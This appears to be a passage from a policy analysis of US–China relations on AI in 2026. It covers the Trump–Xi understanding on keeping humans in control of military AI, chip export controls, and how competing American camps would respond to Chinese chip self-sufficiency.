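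Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise is broader than the one in Peru, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less certain. VOA notes that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, and they still have to decide what counts as a major military action.

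None of these accounts mentions a limit on chips, data centres or training runs. They also do not describe a formal session of the dialogue in Shenzhen or an agreed threshold for reporting incidents. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, and that the presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

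The United States also tightened its chip controls during the trip. The Commerce Department released its remote-access rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. National Law Review expected the rule to take effect when it was published on 19 November, the day of the meeting, but ETV Bharat reports that it applied immediately. Xi went ahead with the meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that competition would not affect the military understanding. For now, both governments are treating AI safety talks and chip controls separately, much as Washington and Moscow did with arms control and CoCom.

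### What Chinese officials say they want

Xi has presented AI as a field where the two countries can compete within limits. In Washington he said they had more reasons to cooperate than to compete, and should each use their strengths "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* quotes his hope for "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he again called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

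A government that is behind has good reason to want a race in which countries can catch up. Chip controls are the most obvious form of "guarding against each other", so Xi's cooperative language also serves China's interest in ending them. He could want that and still be sincerely concerned about accidents.

Beijing's response to Amodei shows how it views proposals that combine the two subjects. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry criticised Amodei's essay within two days and that Beijing dismissed his plan as a Cold War script. Under the plan, American companies would slow down only as much as they could without losing their lead, while Washington continued to deny China the means to catch up. A Chinese official could accept all of Amodei's warnings about AI and still reject those terms. The ministry's reaction is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown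 that bound both countries equally, which nobody in the American government has offered.

Chinese academics have been more hopeful about the official talks. An assessment of the May summit from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and credits the meeting with making dialogue on the subject more pragmatic.

Trump has claimed that China shares his dislike of new rules, writing before the September talks that both countries wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". By November the two leaders sounded further apart in public. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

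### What each camp would do about a self-sufficient China

Americans who want to keep denying China advanced chips think chips are the best leverage the United States has. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate hearing that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Some senators want Congress to review chip licences, the Commerce Department to track chips, and the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools.

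This camp says little about what it would do if China became self-sufficient, probably because its members consider that distant. Bessent says China's own chip technology is "probably many years behind". The camp's reasoning implies that it would focus on restricting tools and memory for as long as Chinese factories needed to import them. Once China could make those too, the camp would have no hardware left to withhold and would have to rely on American companies building faster.

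Others want to add controls on more than chips. Amodei asks for stronger protection against model theft and for measures against distillation, and Anthropic refuses to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. These measures would matter more if China had all the chips it needed. By ChinaTalk's estimates, Chinese companies with the same hardware would be about twice as far behind if they could no longer learn from American work. But no government could stop all of that learning, because much of it comes from published research and conversations between engineers. The approach also works only while American companies have something worth copying.

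People who want negotiated limits would treat China's growing self-sufficiency as a reason to hurry. Washington can still offer chips and tools in exchange for inspectors' access to Chinese factories, but the offer will lose value each year that Chinese production improves. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supports a milder form of cooperation and calls international work on safety standards "vitally needed", the Observer reports. In May Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on AI governance. The two governments announced such talks within weeks, but the talks do not cover limits on compute. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

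Dodge and Hochberg are among those who reject arms control with China. Chinese self-sufficiency would not change their view that Beijing would cheat, so they would presumably want the United States to outbuild China rather than negotiate. Trump also rejects international limits on AI development, but he has accepted an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, a promise about military use. He objects more to restraints on American companies than to agreements with Beijing.

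Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued for selling American chips widely so that other countries would build on American technology. Critics, including Amodei, think the security risks outweigh the benefits. Huang's approach depends on Chinese companies still wanting to buy, and Bessent already reports "a paucity of orders" for the H200. If China became self-sufficient, Nvidia would have few customers there even if Washington allowed the sales.
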